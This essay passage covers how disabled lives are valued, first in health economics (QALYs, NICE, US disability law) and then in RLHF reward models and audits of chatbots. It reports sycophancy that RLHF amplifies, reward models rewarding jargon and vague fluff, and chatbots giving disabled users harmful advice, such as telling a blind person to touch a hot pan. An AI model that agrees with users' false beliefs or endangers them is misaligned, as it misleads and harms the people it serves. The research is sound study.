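Most national agencies prefer to ask the public, although the obvious remedy is to ask patients. NICE wants values from a representative sample of the UK population, and agencies in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands also recommend asking the public to value imagined health states. Their usual reason is that people pay for the health service through taxes and should have a say in how it spends the money. A second reason is impartiality, since patients stand to gain from the result and members of the public don't know which conditions they will one day have. Sweden's agency instead recommends using judgements from people who have the condition.

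Paying for a service gives people a claim to decide how much to spend and whom to help, but it does not make them good judges of what a condition is like to live with. Coyne's distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority fits this dispute well. Patients can supply better evidence than the public about life with a condition, because they know more about it. If the public is instead exercising authority over a budget, people should be asked how to divide it, which time trade-off questions never cover. Schneider mentions an alternative, the person trade-off, in which people at least make that kind of decision by choosing between helping two groups that differ in size and health.

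Patients usually give higher values than the public does, but not always. The difference depends on the kind of problem, its severity, how researchers recruit the patients and which technique they use. Patients' better information may not be its only cause. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022) reanalysed the choices of 802 British adults in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* Each adult had chosen ten times between two imagined lives that differed in health and length. The researchers compared people who reported severe or extreme anxiety or depression with similar people who did not, and did the same for pain.

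Elliott and Tsuchiya reasoned that someone with depression may know more than others about depression but has no special knowledge of pain. If experience only improves people's information, depression should change how they value depression but not how they value pain. Instead, Elliott and Tsuchiya found that people with serious anxiety or depression valued those problems much as everyone else did, but rated life with pain as worse than other people did. The two economists conclude that people with serious health problems may have different preferences as well as better information.

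The evidence is tentative, because the comparison did not rule out that people with depression also had more pain. If the conclusion is right, an agency that adopts patients' values is favouring some citizens' preferences over others', and it needs a better argument than that patients know more. The finding also complicates the claim that experience always makes people see ill health more positively, since here the people with a serious problem saw it more negatively.

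### The dilemma about cures

Using patients' higher values creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose the public values life with a condition at 0.6 and the people who live with it value it at 0.9. Using the patients' value, saving one of them for 10 years yields 9 QALYs instead of 6, but curing the condition for 10 years yields 1 QALY instead of 4. For any value *v*, saving a life for 10 years yields 10*v* QALYs and a cure for the same period yields 10(1 − *v*). The two always add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

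Bioethicists call this the QALY trap. The dialysis patients' recorded moods were nearly as good as healthy people's, so a health service that measured quality of life by mood would rightly judge their lives well worth extending. But it would also conclude that freeing them from dialysis would do almost nothing for them, and most people on a transplant list would disagree.

NICE has run into a mild version of the trap, even though its old and new values both come from the public. The new values are generally higher, and NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports how they would have affected 39 past decisions about medicines. For cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that do not extend life and treat conditions other than cancer, such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. That rise means the measured benefit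 fell by more than a third, though the medicines work as well as before. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and it plans to promote the flexibility its methods already allow.

The best-known way to avoid this problem is a method called equal value of life years gained, which counts every year that a treatment adds to a life as a full year, whatever the person's health. The method still uses quality-of-life weights to value health improvements in years the person would have lived anyway.

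| Method | QALYs or equivalent from saving a life for 10 years | From curing the condition for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs with the public's value, 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| QALYs with patients' value, 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Equal value of life years gained, with the public's 0.6 | 10 | 4 |

This solves the problem in the table but creates another. If two drugs each give a dying patient 10 more years, both score 10, even if one leaves her at 0.6 and the other restores her to full health. She would have good reason to want the second. A method called Health Years in Total also gives credit for better health during the added years, so it scores the second drug higher.

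Schneider points out that both methods add something to the QALY that does not come from the public's answers. An economist who wants every number to reflect stated preferences may see this as a defect, while anyone who thinks a disabled person's equal moral worth should not depend on a survey would see it more as a strength.

NICE also multiplies the QALYs from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. The larger multiplier would turn 6 QALYs into 10.2, and it raises the value of a cure as well as the value of a longer life. It doesn't help Alice, because it would turn her −1 into −1.7. Severity also depends on how many QALYs the condition costs, so who qualifies still depends on the public's values.

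Combining the public's answers differently is less promising. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, note that value sets use the mean answer and suggest using another point in the distribution. A planner who dislikes inequality would choose a low point, to protect whoever fares worst. That could be humane for treatments that relieve a condition, but for treatments that extend life it would let the most pessimistic respondents set the value of everyone's extra years.

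### The dispute in American law

The first large American test came from Oregon. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by paying only for treatments above a cut-off on a ranked list. It based the list partly on a telephone survey in which residents rated life with various symptoms and limitations. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying these ratings would violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act by discriminating against disabled people. Oregon revised the list and won approval the following year.

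The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, took up the same complaint in 2019. Its report *Quality Adjusted Life Years* argued that QALYs undervalue treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities, and traced this to a long history of devaluing disabled lives in medicine and health economics. In 2022 the agency followed it with *Alternatives to the QALY*, which describes equal value of life years gained, Health Years in Total and several other methods.

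Opponents of the QALY disagree about whether such methods are enough. In its *QALY Comment* (2024), the consumer group Families USA urged the government to say explicitly that equal value of life years gained was acceptable. The disability rights law centre DREDF had already argued, in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), that using QALYs breaks the law even when an analyst also reports the alternative.

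In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted to ban QALYs from coverage and payment decisions in federal health programmes. According to Stanford Health Policy's *QALY Ban Could Harm People with Disabilities and Chronic Illness*, four health researchers objected that the bill would make it harder to evaluate treatments. The dilemma about cures suggests that people in constant pain might suffer, because a drug that relieves their pain without lengthening their lives shows no benefit unless someone measures quality of life.

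The federal rule that followed in May 2024 is narrower than a ban. It implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and state Medicaid agencies. Georgetown CCF's *Medicaid Drug Rebate Program News and Notes 2024 Edition* (2024) quotes the provision on value assessment, under which recipients may not use "any measure, assessment, or tool that discounts the value of life extension" because of disability, if they use it to deny disabled people an equal opportunity. A fact sheet from HHS, the federal health department, gives the example of a list of covered drugs that assigns less value to extending the lives of people with cystic fibrosis. It adds that the law prohibits only the discriminatory use of a method, not any particular method.

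Another provision covers individual patients. HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that a hospital would break the rule if it refused treatment because a doctor believed a disabled patient's quality of life made that life not worth living. Together, the two provisions still allow a public estimate of quality of life to count in favour of a treatment that improves health, but not against keeping a disabled person alive.

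Both provisions survived a lawsuit in 2026 that removed other parts of the rule. Texas, Alaska and Florida had asked a federal court to strike down the whole rule, and the government settled. In their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the states and HHS asked the judge to remove six provisions that required services in the "most integrated setting" or defined that phrase, which means roughly that disabled people should receive services in the community and not in institutions. The judge agreed on 23 September, as LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports. The value-assessment provision was not one of the six. But the judge dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so they can sue again.

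The rule also cannot keep the public's values out of other countries' decisions. PIPC (2026), a patient advocacy coalition, opposed a proposed federal payment model called GLOBE, arguing that it would import foreign standards based on QALYs. If an American programme bases its drug payments on prices abroad, a British interviewee's opinion of life in a wheelchair could affect those payments even if no American official calculates a QALY.

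### What carries over to AI

Health economics supports the argument about AI most clearly where researchers ask the public directly how good a disabled life is. Many health states fall below zero in the public's pooled answers, but none did in a large sample of people valuing their own health. A larger or more representative sample of the public would not remove this difference. The new British study used a carefully balanced sample of 1,200 people, and their average value for the worst state hardly differs from the average respondents gave in the 1990s.

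AI value learning also has this mismatch between the question people answer and the decision their answers affect. A time trade-off records what someone would want for themselves, and an agency uses it to decide which treatments other people can have. A rater says which of two paragraphs is better, and the finished model may apply what it learned to a question about which patient should get a ventilator. In both cases, people could sincerely object that they never meant their answers to be used that way.

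The dilemma about cures only partly applies to language models. It arises because a QALY calculation uses a single number for each condition. A language model can tell a deaf woman that her life is likely to go well, and tell someone else how to get a cochlear implant, without contradicting itself. The dilemma returns if a hospital or insurer asks the model to score lives or rank treatments, because the model then has to reduce its judgement to something like a health-state value.

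The largest difference is that critics can read a value set. Schneider needed only published tables and some arithmetic to show that a third of the health states in the old British set had values below zero. NICE refused to recommend an earlier value set for England after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. It then asked for stricter checks on the new one and, before inviting comments, published an estimate of which patients might lose. People who think the values are wrong can say which number they object to, and officials have to answer them.

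A reward model contains no such table. Whatever it has learned about paralysis is spread across many internal settings that also affect how it scores grammar, tone and everything else. A developer may not know what value its model assigns to a paralysed person's life, because nobody chose that value. Companies usually keep the reward models behind their commercial products private, so critics have to give the finished system matched cases and infer its values from the answers.

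The Section 504 rule's phrase "measure, assessment, or tool" seems broad enough to cover an AI system that a hospital uses to ration treatment, but not a chatbot company that receives no federal health money. A patient challenging a QALY calculation could point to the 0.6 weight, while a patient challenging the AI system would first have to show that it had applied a discount.

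## How feedback training treats a minority of raters

The formulas developers use to train reward models are public, though nobody can look up the value a reward model places on a disabled life. We can use the formulas to work out what happens to a small group of raters who disagree with the rest, and so test premise 3 of the numbered argument, that a system trained on pooled preferences copies the judgements most of its raters share.

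### From raters' choices to a model's replies

Suppose the parents of the deaf baby ask a model whether to sign, and it drafts two replies. Reply A treats signing as a fallback in case speech fails. Reply B recommends signing from the start and describes the language and community it would open to the child. The reward model gives each reply a score, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two rewards into the probability that a rater will choose A:

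P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) ÷ [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the parents' question, r(x, A) is the reward for giving reply A, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 0.5 if the rewards are equal, 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 if A's reward is higher by 2.

Developers adjust the reward model until it predicts raters' choices as well as it can. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity developers try to make small, as:

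Loss = − average of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

In each comparison, w is the reply the rater chose and l is the one they rejected. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley-Terry formula rewritten in terms of the gap, and log is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the chosen reply already had a much higher reward, and a lot if the rejected one did. The loss does not depend on who the raters are. When many raters compare the same two replies, it is smallest if the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose A.

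The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it began. If this training works perfectly, the result is:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The term π(y | x) is the probability that the finished model answers question x with reply y. Researchers call a full set of these probabilities a policy. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before this stage of training. β (beta) sets how closely training keeps the model to π₀, so the rewards dominate when β is small. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model but is designed to reach the same policy, so the examples below apply to it too.

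### A minority that loses the vote

If 90% of raters choose A with probability 0.8, and the other 10%, who are deaf signers, choose it with probability 0.1, pooled support for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The reward gap that predicts this figure is log(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 0.995. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training and β is 0.2, the trained model is exp(0.995 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 145 times as likely to give A as B. It therefore gives A about 99.3% of the time.

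| β | How often the model gives A, with the signers in the pool | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.9999% |

When β is 1, the model gives reply A exactly as often as the pool chose it. At lower values it exaggerates the majority's preference, and the signers' contribution nearly disappears. With β at 0.2, about one conversation in 145 would produce reply B if the signers took part, and one in 1,025 if they did not.

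Recruiting deaf raters in proportion to their share of the population would therefore change very little. A 10% share of the pool is more than 30 times the proportion of American children born with detectable hearing loss. The signers would have to make up about 43% of the pool for the model to be equally likely to give either reply. Voting tactically would not help them much either, because if they chose B every time, the model would still give A 99.1% of the time.

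In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme version of this "preference collapse". In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% the other. A model that maximised reward, with nothing keeping it close to its starting point, would give the first reply every time. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the signing example, the reward model correctly records that 27% of choices went to B, and the information is lost only when the language model is trained to get the higher reward. Stopping the training early reduces the effect, but the training still moves the model towards the same lopsided result.

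The reward model cannot distinguish this divided pool from one in which every rater wavers and chooses A 73% of the time, because both produce the same data. It therefore treats the signers' steady disagreement as random error. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study of how AI models and disabled people identify ableism, describes the same problem in machine learning generally. Disabled people's data varies so much that it often looks like outliers, which developers often discard as noise.

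Matching the pool exactly would not always be better. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a common misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it in half its answers. On a factual question, such as whether signing harms speech, the parents need the right answer every time. Giving reply A almost every time is objectionable only if A is the worse reply, or if choosing between A and B depends on values that parents should be able to weigh for themselves.

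### A minority that cares more

Comparisons also record little about how strongly people feel. Suppose a reply's utility measures how good it is for a person, and utility gaps affect choices the way reward gaps do in the Bradley-Terry formula. If 90% of people find A better by 0.5 and 10% find B better by 5, B has the higher average utility, because A's advantage contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B's contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But the majority choose A with probability 0.62 and the minority choose it with probability 0.007, so raters choose A about 56% of the time overall. A therefore gets the higher reward. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.2, the finished model gives A 77% of the time.

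Making the minority's preference ten times stronger would leave pooled support for A at 0.56, because minority raters were already choosing B almost every time and could choose it only once per comparison. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) add in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison does not show why someone chose a reply, or whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good.

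*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their choices would make the chatbot mention the grant less. That would spare the majority a small annoyance, but some poorer students could lose their way of paying for college.

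Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if developers compare replies in randomly chosen pairs, a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Even an unlimited supply of such comparisons may not contain enough information to work out which reply has the highest average utility, so no method that uses comparisons alone can always identify it. Borda count does rank replies by average utility if people's individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every reply. That condition fails in the Pell Grant example because one group cares intensely about one kind of reply.

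A Borda count does not always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose there is a third reply, C, which recommends signing alone. 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and each rater always chooses the reply they rank higher. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70% and it wins, even though most raters prefer A. A compromise can therefore succeed if it is among the drafts, but in this example B wins only if the minority is more than a third of the raters.

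In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility its model achieves. If each person's less preferred reply is worth 0, a model that always gave A in the example above would achieve 0.45 when 0.5 was possible, a ratio of 1.11. If the majority cared half as much, A would still win narrowly, with pooled support of 0.507, and the ratio would rise to 2.2.

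Some loss is unavoidable. When the strongest possible preference is a gap of 5, as here, every method that gets one comparison from each person has a worst case of about 2.5 or more. Standard RLHF can do much worse when training holds the model close to its starting point. Its worst case then grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, and it has no limit under some ways of choosing which replies to compare. These worst cases do not predict how much utility an ordinary chatbot loses.

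Distortion can also be low for a whole population but high for a group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate training by a method with the best possible distortion guarantee for the whole population. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, compared with 1.08 under a method that accounted for which groups each person belonged to.

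It is not obvious that a model should maximise average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Average utility would give extra weight to a small group who passionately wanted chatbots to insult disabled people. It is also the wrong measure for the parents' question, because it counts how well replies suit the people who use the system. The baby has the most at stake but cannot rate replies. The parents may be delighted with reply A, so a model could satisfy all its users fully and still advise them badly.

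### Mistakes that voting makes worse

The signers might know something that the other raters do not. Majority voting has a good defence in such cases if most raters are fairly reliable. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the right answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Coyne notes that this reasoning, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, may justify using majority labels on factual questions.

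The same arithmetic makes the majority's label less accurate than a single rater's when raters are wrong more often than right. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, asking 101 raters per question instead of one and taking the majority's answer reduces the share of correct labels from 40% to about 2%. Training on the individual choices instead of the majority's verdict does less damage. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.2, it will give the right answer about 12% of the time after training.

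Real raters are not independent, since they grow up with many of the same films and newspapers. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 40% of the time, as often as a single rater. That is better than the 2% for independent raters, but a bigger pool would not improve it.

Nobody knows how often raters are right about replies that describe disabled people's lives. On some questions they could plausibly be right less than half the time, since most of the emergency staff surveyed about spinal injury expected a worse quality of life than most survivors reported. Raters with the same expectations would find the accurate reply hard to believe, though they might still choose it if it was better written or cited a source. Small improvements in accuracy could have a large effect, because raising each rater's accuracy from 40% to 60% would raise the majority's from 2% to 98%.

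### Who the raters are

Developers publish little about their raters, and almost nothing about whether any of them are disabled. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, reports an optional, anonymous survey of the company's raters. They varied in ethnicity, nationality, age, gender and education, but were more likely to be white and American. The paper does not list disability among these characteristics, although it says that a model's raters should include members of the groups it affects.

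To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not with human values in general. About nine in ten random samples of 40 Americans would include nobody who was deaf or hard of hearing from birth. Raters who had supplied no training data liked the model's replies about as much as those who had, but they probably shared most of the contractors' blind spots about disability.

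These papers are old, and companies now use far more raters and often AI judges, but outsiders have not learned much more about the raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that most reward datasets include limited information about who rates the replies. Even projects that set out to recruit varied raters can leave out disability. PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, sorts participants by nine characteristics, which Elle lists as age, education, employment, English proficiency, gender, marital status, race, religion and region. A researcher could not use those nine to find out whether disabled raters' choices differ from other people's.

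### What tests of reward models have found

No published test appears to report how reward models score replies about disabled people's lives. The closest is by Elle, who tested seven open reward models on BBQ, a question set covering disability status and eight other categories. Each item describes two people and asks, for example, which of them committed a crime. The possible answers are the person a stereotype would suggest, the other person, and "unknown". Several reward models gave stereotyped answers the highest score, some more often than others, but the main results combine all nine categories. Even a separate result for disability would be weak evidence about whether reward models discount disabled lives, since a model could avoid every stereotype about who is competent or honest and still score replies higher for describing deafness as a tragedy.

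A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of replies to the same question, such as what to expect after a spinal injury. The two replies would be equally long and warm but give different estimates of quality of life. Researchers could then check which reply each open reward model scores higher, and ask disabled and non-disabled raters to judge the same pairs.

Tests on other groups suggest that such a study might well find a difference. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average rewards across social groups and found statistically significant differences in every reward model it examined. The better-performing models tended to be fairer. Elle found that reward models match some demographic groups' opinions better than others, and that the ranking of groups is similar across models, so the mismatch is probably not specific to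 one company's training.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a set of rules to translate all the text from mainstream English. Every model was less accurate at identifying the better reply in the translations, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave out the PIN, but in the translation it scored the refusal lower.

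The rest of their evidence is more mixed. All 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher than the rule-based translations, which students who speak African American Language (AAL) had rated as only moderately natural. Only six models scored mainstream English higher on pairs written by people. The study also cannot show that the raters were prejudiced, because the reward models may have had too little AAL in their training data to score it well. Something similar could happen with the written English of some deaf people whose first language is a sign language.

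Reward models do not always copy raters faithfully. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with those of human raters on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. The models, which included chatbots acting as judges, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. In the data used to train the reward models, when only one reply contained jargon, people had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. Yet the trained reward models favoured jargon so heavily that they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. They also gave high scores to vague replies that made many general claims. A reward model might therefore favour an empty paragraph about every disabled person's journey being unique, even if raters of all kinds would rather have facts.

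Whatever causes a tilt in the rewards, the next stage of training tends to enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. If the untrained model's replies with a given feature earn higher rewards on average than its replies without it, gentle training will make that feature more common. For stronger training, the relevant average gives extra weight to the replies with the highest rewards, so a few extremely well-rewarded replies can be enough. Shapira and colleagues traced sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, to raters who favour agreement. In their experiments, the tilt in the rewards predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift.

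Sycophancy could affect disabled people even if raters had no particular view of disability, because a low estimate of a disabled life can come from the user, and training only has to reward agreement. Suppose the parents write that they are afraid signing will stop their son from talking. A model trained to agree will confirm the fear. A man who has just been paralysed may write that his life is over, and the model could reply that it understands why he thinks so and leave out what most people in his position later report.

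### Influences other than raters' beliefs

The calculations assume that non-disabled raters favour the reply that undervalues disabled lives, but they may not if it seems rude. The InstructGPT results suggest that training on raters' choices reduced toxicity more than social bias. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3, the model it was trained from, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias.

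Raters may also care more about accuracy than about their own impressions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, which would favour a reply that cited disabled people's own reports. Others wanted expert opinion, and most American doctors in one survey thought significant disability makes quality of life worse.

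Written guidelines also limit raters' discretion. Coyne describes how some developers check raters' answers against the developers' own "gold-standard" labels. If the guidelines told raters to prefer replies that present signing as valuable in itself, many hearing raters would comply. Suppose hearing raters' average chance of choosing A fell from 0.8 to 0.4, while the signers' stayed at 0.1. Pooled support for A would fall to 0.37, and the finished model would give A about 6.5% of the time instead of 99.3%. Training exaggerates the pooled preference, which erases the minority's view but also magnifies a change in the majority's choices. One good paragraph of guidance could therefore do more for deaf children than hiring many deaf raters.

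A developer who has never thought about signing communities is unlikely to mention them in its instructions to raters. If those instructions only ask for helpful and harmless answers, raters have to fill the gap with their own assumptions. Checking raters against gold-standard labels would make this worse if a deaf signer lost work for disagreeing with a hearing developer's answer.

Reward models carry over values from pretraining, which is the strongest reason to doubt that raters are the main cause. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same preference data. For the question "What,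 in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

More generally, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models, before anyone had collected any comparisons. When they trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable. It could plausibly affect advice about disability, especially about goods that depend on a relationship, such as Johnson's morning with her assistant, but whether it does is unknown.

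Pretraining also affects the finished model through the reference policy, π₀. Suppose the model gave reply A 90% of the time before feedback training, because most of what people have written about deafness treats signing as second best. Suppose also that the raters are better informed than those writers and choose B 60% of the time. With β at 0.2, the finished model would still give A about 54% of the time. Anyone who saw only its answers might blame the raters for this, although their feedback had raised B's share from 10% to about 46%. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to ask the model the same questions before and after feedback training.

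## How AI models describe and advise disabled people

Outside researchers who cannot examine a company's reward model can still audit its finished chatbot. They vary whether a request mentions disability and compare the responses.

Audits can uncover several faults. Suppose a blind woman asks a chatbot to help her plan for retirement. The model stereotypes her if it assumes that a relative manages her money. It serves her poorly if it recommends an app that doesn't work with a screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud. It places a low value on her life if it implies that a blind person has little to look forward to. A model can have any of these faults without the others. The argument about majority preferences mainly concerns the low value placed on disabled lives, but most audits measure stereotyping or quality of service.

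The earliest audits tested simpler systems. Researchers at Penn State found significant implicit bias against disabled people in every language model they examined. *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) describes later work at the university on commercial tools that rate text as positive, negative or toxic. Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, reported on two chatbot studies from 2024. In one, ChatGPT marked down CVs that listed disability-related achievements. In the other, ChatGPT and Gemini described disabled people as having fewer good qualities and more limitations than non-disabled people. Since then, auditors have tested many more models and paid more attention to faults that readers could easily miss.

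### Answers to everyday questions

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) put 234 ordinary questions to 21 models, then asked each question nine more times, naming a different type of disability each time. The questions covered education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. One asked how to plan for an emergency fund, and one of its variants asked how to do so "as a person with Speech Impairments". A word-list program scored the tone of each answer, a second program scored how favourably the answer portrayed people, and another AI model graded its accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity.

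The main results give the share of disability answers that scored at least 5% worse than the matching neutral answer. For tone and portrayal, that share was between 47% and 62% for every model. Chance could produce similar figures. If naming a disability made no difference and scores varied randomly between answers, somewhat under half of the disability answers would still score at least 5% worse. For questions about mental health, the tone was worse in 44% of pairs, which is about what chance would produce. Panda and colleagues also report that average scores fell significantly, so chance is not the whole explanation, but the percentages don't show how far the scores fell.

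A more negative tone can also be appropriate. An honest answer about hotels for a wheelchair user has to mention steps, narrow doors and booking systems that make mistakes. A program that rates tone from a word list will give that answer a lower score because it contains words such as "problem" and "difficulty". A cheerful answer that left out the barriers would score higher, though it would be less useful. Tone worsened most often for hospitality questions (66%) and for questions about hearing (67%).

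The grades for quality are more informative. The disability answer was graded at least 5% lower in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% for GPT-4o and 57% for the worst model, a very small version of Qwen. Most of the declines were probably modest, since in a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B the grade fell by at least 20% in only 12% of pairs. In that check, however, 58% of pairs had a drop of at least 5%, compared with 45% in the main results.

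Some of the mistakes are obvious without any grading, and they serve disabled people badly on any theory of wellbeing. Llama-3.1-8B recommended screen readers and Braille for people with hearing impairments, and wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments. Another answer included a made-up credit card for people with mental health conditions.

Worse answers to questions that mention an impairment may not be due to a low opinion of disabled people. A question about saving money with a speech impairment requires more specialised knowledge than one about saving money in general. A fairer comparison would also include questions with an unrelated detail, such as working night shifts, to test whether any unusual request lowers the quality of the answer. When the researchers gave two models a list of assistive technologies sorted by impairment, the grades for most answers about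 speech improved, while those for most answers about vision fell slightly. If prejudice were the only problem, the list would probably not have improved the answers about speech.

### Harms that disabled people identified

An AI judge can have the same bias it is supposed to detect. The grades in AccessEval closely matched those of three human annotators, but that agreement would not reveal a mistake that the AI judge and the annotators both made. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), three researchers at Microsoft, relied on disabled people instead. They held workshops with more than 100 disabled people to find out which outputs harmed them, and disabled contributors could veto any proposed category of harm. The researchers then wrote 175 prompts, gave them to three models, and had two of four annotators with experience of disability label each of the 525 replies.

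After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the replies counted as harmful. The rate was 32.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, 22.9% for Grok-3 and 16.0% for Phi-4. The team had written just over half of the prompts to provoke bad answers, so people would probably meet fewer harmful replies in ordinary use. But even among replies to innocent questions, 13.9% were harmful. One told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave someone who felt unsafe leaving the house a full list of what could go wrong outside, which could make the fear worse.

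OpenAI's moderation tool flagged just 1% of the harmful replies, and a program built to detect hate speech flagged 2%. A company that checked its model only with automatic filters like these would conclude that the model hardly ever harmed disabled people.

The overall rate of harmful replies depends heavily on how one counts the 143 replies on which the two annotators disagreed. It would be 13% if none of those were harmful and 40% if all of them were. The person who settled these disagreements was an expert in making models fail but had no experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues report that this person noticed fewer of the subtle harms. The two annotators had no direct experience of deafness. DisaBench also lacks matched neutral prompts, so it cannot show that non-disabled people get better answers, but the advice about the hot pan is dangerous even if they get the same advice.

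### Stories about people with intellectual disabilities

For *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five leading AI systems write roughly 25,000 short stories. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*. The characters did ordinary things, such as crossing a street, going to a shop or working.

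In all five systems, the characters with intellectual disabilities had more supervision and made fewer of their own decisions. They were often younger, even when the request gave no age, and more often served as an inspiration to others. Other characters sometimes hesitated to include them. *Is AI Fair?* (2026), a press release from Special Olympics, which led the study, adds that in some cases these stories were over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone.

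A ratio that large can arise even when paternalistic stories are rare. If 10 of the 12,500 ordinary stories and 1,000 of the 12,500 stories about people with intellectual disabilities were paternalistic, the ratio would be 100, yet 92% of the second group would not be paternalistic. The ratio is hard to interpret without the percentage for each group.

Another weakness is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the stories, and a separate copy of it judged all of them for bias. If GPT-4-Turbo associates intellectual disability with dependence, it might read "her friend waited with her at the kerb" as supervision when the character has an intellectual disability and as friendship when she doesn't. Researchers could check this by deleting the diagnosis from each story before the judge reads it.

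Some difference in support would also be realistic, because many people with intellectual disabilities have help with daily tasks. But the difference should be judged against how they actually live, and Special Olympics points out that many live independently and make decisions without a carer. The findings about age are harder to excuse. A model that portrays a 40-year-old as a child could give bad advice about work, sex or money, and adults with Down syndrome in the quality-of-life studies often wanted more independence than they had.

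### Advice to autistic people

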